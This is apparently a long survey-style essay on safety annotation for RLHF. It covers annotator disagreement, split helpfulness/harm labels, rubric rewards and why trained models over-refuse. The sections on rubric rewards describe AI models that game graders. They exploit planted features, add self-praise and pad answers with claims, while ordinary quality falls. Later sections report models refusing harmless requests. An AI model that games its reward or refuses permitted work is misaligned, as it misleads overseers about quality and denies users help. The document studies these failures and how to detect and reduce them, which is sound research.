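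Developers who never chose a voting rule have still ended up with Borda count, which can be a strange way to decide between A and B because it also depends on the other answers. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, and a third answer, C, is added that everybody likes less than B. If the 60% rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, then A wins 60% of its comparisons, while B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%. B now ranks first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

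The usual method ranks answers correctly by their average value if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same pattern for every answer, with some mild conditions on that pattern. Random slips of judgement can meet these conditions. Differences over answers to dangerous requests often don't, because people react in much the same way to advice about earplugs but disagree about a drug dose.

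Recording which 40% of annotators chose B doesn't fix the problem by itself, because it doesn't show how much they would lose. PRISM's slider helps, but two people with equally strong preferences may give different scores, such as 80 and 60. Asking people how strongly they feel also gives them a reason to exaggerate, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can have a reason to misreport their preferences even when they only make plain choices. They add that following the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so the average isn't necessarily the right target.

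### Methods that keep the split

Suppose 100 annotators judge the barking-dog answer that names a drug and a dose, and 38 call it unsafe. A majority vote labels the answer safe, even though 18 of the 20 annotators who work with animals call it unsafe.

The simplest alternative is a soft label, which records the proportion of annotators who chose each rating. A classifier would learn to give this answer a 38% chance of being called unsafe, and the developer could set a visible threshold, such as blocking anything above 30%. But the soft label doesn't show that nearly all the people who work with animals objected.

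Another method predicts a separate label for each annotator. Aroyo and colleagues describe earlier work on hate speech that used a single model, mostly shared across annotators, with a separate output for each one. Given a new answer about sedating a dog, such a model might predict that the animal workers would object and most others wouldn't. The developer could then send the answer to an expert. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) discusses both methods as alternatives to majority voting. In its experiments, keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity more than majority voting did.

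Predicting an individual annotator's judgements takes a lot of data from that person. The median annotator completed 26 conversations in Community Alignment and 6 in PRISM. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) propose fitting the reward model to each user, because ordinary training averages over people who want different things. This makes sense for tone or religious outlook, but it is a bad way to decide how to answer a dangerous request, since a reward model fitted to the angry neighbour might score a response that gives the drug dose highly.

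Jury-style methods use the predicted labels but require the developer to decide whose labels count. A jury of 12 with the same makeup as the 100 annotators would have two or three animal workers. On average, between four and five of its members would call the answer unsafe, so the answer would probably pass. On a jury with six animal workers, about seven members would call it unsafe on average, so it would probably fail. The developer has to defend the choice of jury, but that choice is at least specific.

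Siththaranjan and colleagues keep the differences inside the reward model. Their distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of one number. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that an annotator prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard bell curve. Say the dose answer has a mean reward of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, and the earplug answer has 1 and 0.5. The model then predicts that 63% of annotators prefer the dose. A cautious developer can compare the bottom 1% of each range instead of the means. The dose answer's value there is about −5.0 and the earplug answer's about −0.2, so the earplugs win.

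They tested this on Anthropic's combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, using pairs in which one answer gave in to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model preferred the jailbroken answer in 25.1% of pairs. One of the two distributional versions reduced this to 13.4% with the cautious rule, which used the bottom 1%, while its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Without the rule, the same version preferred the jailbroken answer in 32.1% of pairs, so the improvement came from the rule. However, the rule might favour bland answers that nobody strongly likes or dislikes, and it penalises disagreement about harmless topics, such as jokes, in the same way as disagreement about dangerous ones, such as poison.

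MaxMin-RLHF, which Chua and colleagues mention among methods for diverse preferences, applies a stricter rule. It scores answers separately for different groups and tries to raise the result of the group that does worst. In the 60/40 example, the minority is worse off by 10 if everyone gets A, while the majority is worse off by only 1 if everyone gets B, so the rule picks B. On a dangerous request, though, the group that does worst could be the people who want the dangerous answer, so someone must first decide which groups deserve protection.

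*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats each group's preferences as a separate goal and looks for models that can't do better for one group without doing worse for another. This rules out answers that are bad for everybody, but it allows both A and B in the 60/40 example, so the developer still has to choose between them.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is cost. Ten labels for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts would cost at least $330,000 at a dollar per label, and ten people may be too few to compare groups. Developers could collect many labels only where people are likely to disagree. Saakyan and colleagues trained small language models to predict which items people would disagree on and reached an F1 score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect. That is only slightly better than flagging every item, which would score about 0.67 on a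 test set where people disagree on half the items. Using models to imitate the missing annotators looks worse. On the dataset with all four cultural groups, the models they tried didn't consistently beat a rule that called everything unsafe. For now, it seems safer to pay for extra labels on a sample of prompts, as Community Alignment did.

Detailed records also threaten annotators' privacy. If you sort the 104 people in DICES-350 by two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups, each combination contains three or four people on average. PRISM links profiles to conversations about subjects such as abortion and religion. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes, checked for personal details and banned users of the data from identifying people, but they accept that some risk remains. A developer can reduce the risk by storing fewer traits or keeping the detailed profiles private,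 but this makes it harder for outsiders to check whose views shaped the model.

Group labels can also encourage stereotypes, because a model might learn that "women" or "Indians" hold a view that many of them don't. Ali and colleagues found Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity ratings within the groups they compared, so people in the same group often disagreed. This is a good reason to use demographic groups to recruit a varied set of annotators and to keep their individual labels. Demographic groups are much less useful for guessing what a particular user wants.

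The hardest objection is that some judgments about harm shouldn't be decided by vote. If 60% of annotators liked a recipe for poisoning a neighbour's dog, it would still be wrong to give it out. This worry isn't only theoretical, since the DICES experts disagreed with the crowd, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that their crowd's criteria may conflict with safety.

Recording annotators' votes doesn't oblige a developer to follow them. A developer can fix some limits in advance and use annotators' differences only within them. OpenAI did something like this when it asked over 1,000 people about the rules for its models. It adopted some of their suggested changes, postponed others and rejected some on principle or because they weren't practical. This approach leaves the developer with the final say over the limits, a power that many supporters of keeping annotators' differences wanted to share.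 But a vote among annotators wouldn't necessarily be fairer, because the people an answer could hurt, such as the owner of the barking dog, may not be among them.

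## Does splitting the judgement give better labels and better models?

Advocates of splitting the judgement claim that annotators will agree more often when they judge helpfulness and harm separately, and that models trained on the separate labels will be more helpful and less harmful. Most of the evidence comes from the Peking University group that proposed the method, and nearly all of it concerns small models.

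### Agreement between annotators

*Safe RLHF* provides the fairest comparison of labels. The main project asked annotators to judge helpfulness and safety separately. For comparison, the researchers took the answers from the first round of training and had annotators give one overall preference per pair. Annotators agreed on 61.7% of the overall labels, compared with 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. When researchers inspected a tenth of the data, they approved at least 90% of the separate labels and fewer than 80% of the overall ones.

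For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues reported much higher agreement on the safe/unsafe label than on the separate rankings. The table also shows agreement roughly corrected for chance, on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. Chance agreement is one half for the comparisons, and for the safe/unsafe label it is based on the 55% of the dataset labelled unsafe.

| Dataset | What annotators judged | Agreement | Corrected for chance |
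|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Overall preference | 61.7% | 0.23 |
| Safe RLHF | Helpfulness | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| Safe RLHF | Safety | 66.5% | 0.33 |
| BeaverTails | Helpfulness ranking | 62.4% | 0.25 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness ranking | 60.9% | 0.22 |
| BeaverTails | Safe or unsafe | 81.7% | 0.63 |

BeaverTails' separate rankings are therefore about as inconsistent as the overall label in Safe RLHF. This doesn't refute the claim, because the two papers may have counted agreement on different answers and in different ways. But they probably describe the same models and much of the same data, since both report a test accuracy of 78.13% for the first reward model and an accuracy of 95.62% on safe/unsafe labels for the first cost model. If agreement on helpfulness can be 69% in one count and 62% in another, a gap of five to seven points between label formats could easily have some other cause.

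Agreement on the harmlessness ranking was particularly disappointing. It was slightly lower than for helpfulness, but should have been higher because safe answers must rank above unsafe ones, which settles the order of any pair with one of each. The 81.7% agreement on the safe/unsafe label is good, but it mostly reflects the 14 category questions.

A developer who splits the judgement needs both labels. If agreement on helpfulness and on safety were independent, two annotators in Safe RLHF would have given the same pair of labels about 46% of the time (0.69 × 0.665). Random guessing would produce matching pairs 25% of the time, so agreement corrected for chance is about 0.28, not far above the 0.23 for overall labels. This standard is strict because it counts a match on only one label as disagreement, but it shows that part of the advantage of splitting comes from asking an easier question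 each time.

The approval rates are hard to interpret. The group sent back batches of split labels that missed its 90% threshold, so the "at least 90%" figure is partly a result of that rule. The researchers had also coached the annotators in applying the split, and the annotators had passed a test against the researchers' answer key, which only 70 of about 200 candidates did. *Safe RLHF* doesn't describe comparable preparation for overall labels, so some of the fall to below 80% may have occurred because the annotators were new to the task.

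PKU-SafeRLHF, the later dataset, has both overall and split labels on the same pairs, so it could have improved on this. Ji and colleagues report 82% to 88% agreement among annotators, inspectors, researchers and GPT-4, but their table doesn't separate agreement on overall labels from agreement on split ones.

### Results from the trained models

In the BeaverTails experiments, Ji and colleagues trained several versions of Alpaca-7B and had GPT-4 compare each version's answers with the original model's. The table shows how often each version won.

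| Labels | Training method | More helpful | More harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Safe RLHF, with its usual cost model | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Split | Safe RLHF, with cost set by the highest of 14 harm classifiers | 74.0% | 64.5% |
| Split | Safe RLHF, with cost set by the average of those classifiers | 69.4% | 59.1% |
| Overall | PPO with one reward | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data | PPO with one reward | 64.9% | 66.2% |

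The model in the top row beats the model trained on overall labels by 20 points on helpfulness and 14 on harmlessness, which the paper attributes to separating the two preferences. That explanation is doubtful because the models in the two rows below also used split labels and the same algorithm, but scored harm differently, and they won on harmlessness less often than the overall-label model did. Splitting the labels was therefore not enough by itself to make the top model safer.

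For PKU-SafeRLHF, Ji and colleagues repeated the comparison on three small Llama-based models, each tuned on the Alpaca instruction data. The win rates are again against the same model before preference training. Nobody reported a direct comparison between the two trained versions, so the last column gives an estimate based on the Bradley-Terry formula, calculated by dividing one version's odds of beating the original by the other's.

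| Base model | Quality | Overall labels | Split labels | Estimated wins for split over overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 1 | Helpfulness | 81.4% | 87.3% | 61% |
| Alpaca 1 | Harmlessness | 86.1% | 86.5% | 51% |
| Alpaca 2 | Helpfulness | 84.3% | 87.4% | 56% |
| Alpaca 2 | Harmlessness | 88.6% | 94.0% | 67% |
| Alpaca 3 | Helpfulness | 82.5% | 87.8% | 60% |
| Alpaca 3 | Harmlessness | 86.8% | 92.5% | 65% |

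Models trained on split labels did better in all six comparisons, although the harmlessness result on Alpaca 1 was nearly a tie. This is encouraging, but the training algorithm changed along with the labels. The models with overall labels were trained with ordinary RLHF and one reward model, while those with split labels were trained with Safe RLHF, which adds a cost model, a multiplier that changes during training, and safe/unsafe labels that the other models never received. Any of these additions could produce a gain of a few points.

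In the same experiment, models trained on BeaverTails' split labels, also with Safe RLHF, did worse on every measure than models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's overall labels. On Alpaca 2, their harmlessness win rates were 63.8% and 88.6% respectively. The paper uses this comparison only to promote PKU-SafeRLHF, its new dataset. PKU-SafeRLHF has more varied prompts, fewer garbled answers and labels that annotators made with GPT-4's help. In this case at least, better data mattered far more than whether the labels were split.

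### Separating the labels from the algorithm

The fixed-weight runs in *Safe RLHF* also used split labels, so comparing them with the PPO model trained on overall labels gives a partial ablation without the moving multiplier. The paper's text compares the fixed-weight models and the PPO model with Safe RLHF, but not with each other, and the results appear only as points on a chart. The ablation is partial because the fixed-weight models also had the extra safe/unsafe labels.

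In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained separate reward models on the helpfulness pool of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, the harmlessness pool, and both pools together. They kept the training method constant, using the Bradley-Terry loss each time. They repeated this for six small models and three random seeds, producing 54 reward models, and tested them on benchmarks where a reward model has to pick the better answer.

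They conclude that mixing the objectives does damage, because the mixed models often did worse than the specialist for the task in question. Their results on XSTest, a set of boundary prompts and truly unsafe ones, suggest a more favourable reading:

| Trained on | Prefers the refusal when it should | Prefers the answer when it should | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness pool | 98.7% | 5.8% | 52% |
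| Helpfulness pool | 11.5% | 91.4% | 51% |
| Both pools | 86.1% | 63.9% | 75% |

Each specialist mostly picks the same kind of answer whatever the prompt, so it does very well on one half and very badly on the other. A developer with two such models still has to combine their scores, and this wasn't tried in the experiment. The same problem weakens the paper's measure of lost ability, which is how often the mixed model is right on items that at least one specialist got right. When the specialists nearly always disagree, one of them is almost always right, so the measure is nearly the same as the mixed model's accuracy.

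The evidence from inside the models is more persuasive. Tanwar and Atanasova identified the neurons (individual units of the network) that were most active on each objective's data. About half were the same for helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in a mixed model lowered its score on safety tasks by 10 points, while switching off those specific to one objective lowered it by about a point at most. When they copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialist into the mixed model, the two copies tended to push its safety judgements in opposite directions. It does seem difficult for one network to hold both objectives, at least when it is as small as GPT-2.

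This supports training two reward models. It is weaker evidence about what to ask annotators, because Anthropic's two pools have no overall labels to compare with.

### Rubrics and reward models trained on preferences

Written criteria divide the judgement much more finely than two labels do. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of using such criteria with Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on preference pairs. They report that the model's training included a preference dataset specifically for safety.

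Their own system, SVR, also learns from preferences. It starts with about 36,600 pairs from HelpSteer3, an open dataset. A language model reads the chosen and rejected answers and proposes criteria that tell them apart, and these are added to a shared bank of about a thousand. A small network then learns which criteria suit which prompts and how much weight to give each. After each round, the system finds pairs it gets wrong or barely gets right, has a language model write tempting but inferior answers to those prompts, and adds criteria that expose the faults. To compare two new answers, it selects six criteria using only the prompt, and a grader model applies them.

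The simpler alternative is to let the grader write its own rubric after reading the prompt. The table gives accuracy on the safety parts of three benchmarks. The grader is OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B in every row but the first.

| Method | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | RubricBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model | 95.7% | 96.7% | 77.5% |
| Grader choosing directly | 91.4% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
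| Grader with its own rubric | 88.1% | 84.4% | 48.8% |
| Grader with SVR's criteria | 82.8% | 72.4% | 83.8% |
| Grader with human-written rubrics | not tested | not tested | 92.5% |

All three benchmarks test only how well a system picks the better answer, not how a model trained with that system turns out. RewardBench's safety part checks whether the system prefers refusals to dangerous or offensive requests and compliance with harmless ones. RewardBench 2 has harder comparisons and, in its original form, asks for the best of several answers. RubricBench uses pairs selected because superficial features make the worse answer look better, and each pair has a human-written rubric.

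On the first two benchmarks, the reward model is clearly best, and the grader does worse with SVR's criteria than with no criteria. But HelpSteer3 covers general questions, code, science and several languages, with no category for safety, so SVR had little chance to learn when a refusal is right, and we can't judge rubrics in general from these results. RuleAdapter's reward model, which learned from labels based on safety rules, scored almost as high as Skywork on the same part of RewardBench. The choice of safety data may well explain more of the gap than the choice between criteria and a single score.

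RubricBench reverses the order. With human-written rubrics, the same grader improves from 60.0% to 92.5%, so it can judge these pairs well when given suitable criteria. When it writes its own rubric, it does no better than chance. Sun and colleagues explain that models tend to list generic qualities such as clarity and completeness, which both answers usually have. However, the percentages suggest that the safety part has only about 80 pairs, so SVR's lead over Skywork would be only five pairs. Developers also can't have people write a rubric for every prompt in a large training run.

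The weights given to the criteria also matter. When Sun and colleagues weighted SVR's six selected criteria equally, its accuracy across all of RubricBench fell from 82.8% to 64.3%, a much bigger loss than in the ENCORE experiments. SVR can also make mistakes because its criteria leave out something basic. In one example, a user wanted a graduate-school statement polished, and SVR rated a tidy list of suggestions above the reply that contained the polished statement, because none of its criteria covered whether the reply had done the task.

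### How models game rubric rewards

A reward that ranks a fixed set of answers well can still fail in training, when the model learns to produce answers that score highly without being good. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI studied this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with a separate rubric for each prompt. One grader model supplied the reward, and three stronger models from different companies checked its decisions without influencing training.

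The team's main measure, the exploitation rate, is the share of newly met criteria, weighted by importance, that all three stronger models reject. Newly met criteria are those the grader has started marking as met since the last check, 25 training steps earlier. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science, so by the end most of the model's apparent gains came from satisfying the grader wrongly. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Larger policy models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise on medical questions when GPT-4o-mini was the grader.

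Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 cases in which one of two graders wrongly marked a criterion as met. In 36% of cases, the criterion required several things and the answer supplied only some, such as a dose without the required daily maximum. In 35%, the grader credited something that the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, the grader accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weaker grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the other, but the proportions of each kind were similar. Splitting compound criteria into narrow yes-or-no questions should reduce the first kind of mistake.

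Problems remained with the stronger grader. The three checking models preferred the trained medical model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by about one point but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by almost three. Around 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% was on criteria that checked for errors or unwanted content. In line with this weighting, the answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

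Safety rubrics such as DiagSafe's often have the opposite balance because they mostly list harms to avoid. A model would therefore score well by refusing, but would gain little by padding its answers with facts.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, took a more controlled approach and planted the flaw themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B with this reward:

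reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × b

Here b is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a fixed format. The researchers recorded the ordinary score separately, so they could see when the total rose while real quality stalled or fell.

Gaming appeared in six of eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. The model tended to start using a feature sooner if it already appeared in good answers. Self-praise was initially rarer in successful answers than in poor ones, and the model took more than 450 steps to adopt it in both sets of prompts. On HealthBench, a medical test, ordinary rubric training raised the score from the untrained model's 42.8 to 47.4, but the run that rewarded self-praise ended at 36.1.

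A developer doesn't normally have a clean score to compare with, so both teams looked for other warning signs. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads only the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores from training. It compares early answers with later ones, guesses what the model might be exploiting, tests the guess by counting, and narrows down when the change began. Its best version found gaming in all six runs, and its estimate of when the gaming began was off by 20 steps on average. Monitors that judged the records step by step missed the gaming in half of the runs. Each run had only one planted flaw, though, so gaming was easier to detect than it would be with a real grader, which has many overlapping biases.

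Mahmoud and colleagues use a warning sign that doesn't require a judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they calculate how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric. In training with the weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the stronger models' scores peaked. The weak grader's own score kept rising to the end of training, so that score alone would not have shown when to stop.

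Reward models that give one overall score have a very similar problem. When a model is trained against a learned reward model, true quality usually rises, peaks and then declines (*Rubric Dropout*, 2026). Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-grader run did the same on HealthBench, peaking at step 200 and losing a quarter of its gain by step 450. The exploits also look similar, since length and false confidence appeal to human annotators too. With one overall score, a developer can see that two judges disagree but not what they disagree about. Rubrics make the cause easier to trace, because a second grader can check each criterion and find the ones that the first grader credits too generously. *Rubric Dropout* uses such a check every 20 steps.

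However, only an overall judgement revealed that the medical model's answers had become worse. Neither Mahmoud's team nor Wang's trained a matching model using an ordinary reward model, so their results don't show which kind of reward is easier to game.

### An experiment that would decide the question

Researchers could run a version of this comparison without collecting new labels, because PKU-SafeRLHF already has overall and split labels for the same pairs. They would convert each pair's split labels into a single preference with a fixed rule, such as preferring the safe answer when only one is safe and the more helpful answer otherwise. They would then train two copies of a model with DPO on the same number of pairs, one using the converted labels and the other using the annotators' overall choices. Only pairs where the two labels differ could cause a difference between the models, and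 researchers could count those pairs before training either one.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) is a rough precedent from outside safety. It took one reward model and trained it further on either ratings converted into pairs or direct comparisons, with similar settings. The two versions scored 92.9% and 93.7% respectively on RewardBench. If splitting the judgement has an effect as small as this 0.8-point difference, a single training run of each kind won't detect it reliably.

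The full experiment would need new labels, because GPT-4's suggestions may have influenced PKU-SafeRLHF's split labels and overall labels differently. After equal practice with both formats, each annotator would give overall labels to half of their pairs and split labels to the other half, in random order and without seeing any pair twice. This would also allow a fair comparison of annotator agreement. Split labels take longer, so the researchers should also run a second comparison that gives both formats the same total annotator time, with more pairs labelled in the overall format.

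Researchers would fit one reward model to the overall labels and separate models to the helpfulness and harm labels, leaving out the additional safe/unsafe labels. Using the same PPO setup, they would then train one language model on the overall reward and several others on helpfulness minus a fixed weight times harm, with a different weight for each. They would repeat all the training with several random seeds. People would compare the models' answers, including answers to boundary prompts. Detecting a true win rate of 55% with reasonable confidence takes about 800 prompts.

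On a plot of helpfulness against harmfulness, the models trained on split labels would form a curve from very helpful to very cautious, and the model trained on overall labels would be a single point. If some model on the curve is both more helpful and less harmful than the overall-label model, the split labels are better. If the overall-label model lies on the curve, splitting only lets the developer choose a different balance between helpfulness and caution.

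## Why models trained on human safety ratings refuse harmless requests

Early chatbots trained with RLHF often refused harmless requests. In an example from Lambert, a model asked about killing a Linux process, which means closing a program, declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Researchers attribute these refusals to three features of the human ratings used in training.

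Models may refuse harmless requests because annotators prefer caution. If so, their labels should favor refusals over useful answers even on harmless prompts, and a developer would need different annotators. The instructions may instead be too vague. Labels should then reflect annotators' personal habits wherever the instructions don't cover a case, and should change when the instructions are reworded. A third possibility is that the dataset contains too few examples of bad refusals. A model could then over-refuse even if every label were correct, and adding some refusals with low ratings should fix most of the problem.

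### Evasive answers in 2022

Anthropic's researchers encountered over-refusal when they trained models on their Helpful and Harmless data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that many of their earlier models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A model can score well on red-teaming prompts just by recognising harmful requests and replying "I can't answer that", which is easier to learn than being helpful. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly solved the problem.

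*Constitutional AI* later traced the evasiveness to the labels. Its main text says that annotators had picked the more harmless answer, while a footnote suggests that asking them to pick the more harmful one may have contributed. An empty reply does well under either instruction, so annotators could have produced these labels without liking evasive answers.

Getting rid of evasive answers was one of four stated reasons for developing Constitutional AI. The researchers started with a model trained only to be helpful, had it criticise and rewrite its harmful answers using written principles, and trained it on the rewrites. They then replaced human harmlessness labels with about 183,000 comparisons labelled by a model, but still used human labels for helpfulness. The finished model was "virtually never evasive" and usually explained its objections. With too much training, though, it could become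 harsh or add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

This doesn't show what caused the evasiveness, because the researchers changed the answers, the criterion and the judge all at once. Their evaluation provides a better clue. They told annotators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, and the older model trained on human harmlessness labels lost much of its lead in harmlessness over a model trained only to be helpful. The researchers believe the new instruction caused this, although they had also switched annotator suppliers.

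### OpenAI's comparison of human ratings and rules

Mu and colleagues had already seen annotators rely on personal habits. For example, some favoured the US suicide hotline for users everywhere. For the main comparison with Rule-Based Rewards, which score answers using a grader model's yes-or-no judgements, the team used annotators who had labelled similar prompts for several months.

The annotators sampled four answers to each prompt and rated them from 1 to 7 using detailed guidelines. When the model should have refused, a perfect refusal got 7, a long-winded one got less, and an answer with disallowed content got 1. They also had to make the four scores as varied as possible, sampling new answers if necessary. These safety ratings made up about 1% of the reward model's training data, and the rest covered helpfulness.

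The first model trained on this data refused every harmless prompt in the test set. It also got a perfect safety score.

The researchers traced the unnecessary refusals to the answers that annotators had collected. Only a third of the harmless prompts had a badly rated refusal among their answers. The training set had 2,679 harmless prompts and the same number that called for a hard refusal, so it contained about three well-rated refusals for every badly rated one.

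Suppose an annotator rates four answers to a question about how much exercise a beagle needs. One is good, one is vague, one is wrong and one is off topic. None is a refusal, so even correct ratings teach the reward model nothing about refusing this question. The reward model also learns from prompts about poisoning dogs that a short apology and a refusal should get the highest scores, and it may apply this to the beagle question. OpenAI's first reward model similarly scored needless refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. The helpfulness data contained no unsafe requests, so it probably taught the reward model little about when to refuse.

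To repair the data, the researchers replaced one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal from a handmade list of about 50. They didn't need new annotators or scoring guidelines. The retrained model no longer refused everything and became the human-ratings baseline in the table below. WildChat is a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

| Test | Helpfulness data only | With human safety ratings, repaired | With Rule-Based Rewards |
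|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, judged by people | 93.6% | 100% | 97.3% |
| Harmless requests answered, judged by people | 98.1% | 84.7% | 97.0% |
| Safe answers, judged automatically | 87.0% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, judged automatically | 97.8% | 84.4% | 95.0% |
| Safe answers to unsafe WildChat prompts | 69.3% | 99.8% | 96.0% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 99.5% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

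The researchers judged that the model trained on human ratings still refused about 15% of harmless requests, compared with 3% for the model trained with Rule-Based Rewards. The human-ratings model was also the safest. It gave unsafe answers to only 0.2% of the unsafe WildChat prompts, compared with 4% for the Rule-Based Rewards model, so a developer worried about rare but serious harm might reasonably choose human ratings. The gap in over-refusal was much smaller on XSTest, at four percentage points.

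The evaluation may favour Rule-Based Rewards somewhat. The automated tests reused propositions from that method's training, though on different prompts. The human evaluators were researchers on the team who knew the policy very well, but they couldn't see which model wrote each answer.

It also isn't a straightforward contest between human and machine judgement, because Rule-Based Rewards don't depend on a reward model learning the rules from examples. When the team added the rules to the reward model trained on human ratings, a medium-sized model answered about 16 percentage points more of the harmless requests. (The paper's appendix gives these results with the safety and refusal columns apparently swapped.)

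### Rewarding safe answers instead of refusals

Refusal training sorts requests into those a model should answer and those it should refuse, which works badly for requests like the barking-dog question. OpenAI has since moved away from it. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a method used for GPT-5 that judges the safety of the answer instead. For prompts related to safety, the reward is

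reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer can be helpful indirectly, for example by explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer alternative. With invented scores, the barking-dog answer that includes a drug dose might get 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, the earplug answer 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, and a flat refusal 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The safety score can't exceed 1, so the refusal can't score higher by being safer than an answer that is already safe, which could happen under Safe RLHF.

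The researchers trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, intending them to differ only in the safety method. A grader model judged their answers to about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. With the new method, answers were safer on "dual-use" prompts, where the user's purpose is unclear, and about as safe on the rest. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts, but only slightly for benign and dual-use ones. So the method seems to have improved how the model declines more than it reduced needless refusals. The scale also favours the new method, because it gives flat refusals the lowest score and credits safety advice and alternatives.

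Outside reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained version. They found the new model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained version more helpful 30% of the time. On 620 biology prompts, some of which only looked dangerous, the grader model scored the new model about half a point higher on helpfulness and no lower on safety.

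*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safe, informative answers, though its own method keeps the refusals and makes them more constructive. Users seem to want such answers too. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people in the US react to chatbot answers while playing users with good or bad motives. Participants liked full answers best. Partial answers, which gave general information without usable details, provoked less than half the negative reaction of a flat refusal, but reward models often ranked them lowest. The partial answers were deliberately vague, with no indication that details had been left out, so some of their appeal may have come from a lack of honesty.

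### Refusal rates in 2026

Lambert writes that over-refusal has become less prominent and that the accepted remedy is to change the training data. Recent measurements suggest that models now refuse few everyday requests. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), three open-weight models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 WildChat prompts, some of which may have been harmful. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations. Claude Opus 5 refused ten and Claude Fable 5 refused three, while the other models refused none. Many of the requests Opus 5 refused were about psychiatric medication or came from users writing as clinicians, who could have good reasons for asking.

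Models still refuse harmless requests that sound harmful. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models with spoken requests of this kind, and Gemini-2.5 refused 66.2% of them on average. All the models refused less often when they also received a written description of the background.

Sometimes the wording alone seems to trigger a refusal. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English but none in Swahili, and more than 60% of the refusals involved race or ethnicity.

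These rates are hard to compare because the tests use different prompts and definitions. *ORFuzz* (2025) found that none of XSTest's harmless prompts triggered over-refusal in three of the five models it tested, so a good score may only mean the test was too easy. Graders also make mistakes. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) checked nearly 219,000 answers that a grader model had marked as refusals and estimated that 36.5% weren't. *RefusalBench* (2026) argues that ranking models by refusal rate alone is misleading in biology, and it includes 15 prompts that a model should refuse. None of these measurements shows how much of the remaining over-refusal comes from human ratings, because developers now train on a mixture of human and model feedback.

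### Which explanation fits best

There is little evidence that annotators generally prefer caution. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) looked for recurring differences between paired answers in seven datasets and measured how well each one predicted people's choices. In Anthropic's data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 percentage points, but so did being uncertain or deflecting the question. On LMArena, a website where the public chooses between two models' answers, refusing lowered the chance by 31 points, even though many of the requests deserved a refusal. These are correlations, but they suggest that Anthropic's annotators wanted models to refuse harmful requests without wanting evasive answers in general. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found that refusals did little to distinguish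 chosen answers from rejected ones in Anthropic's data.

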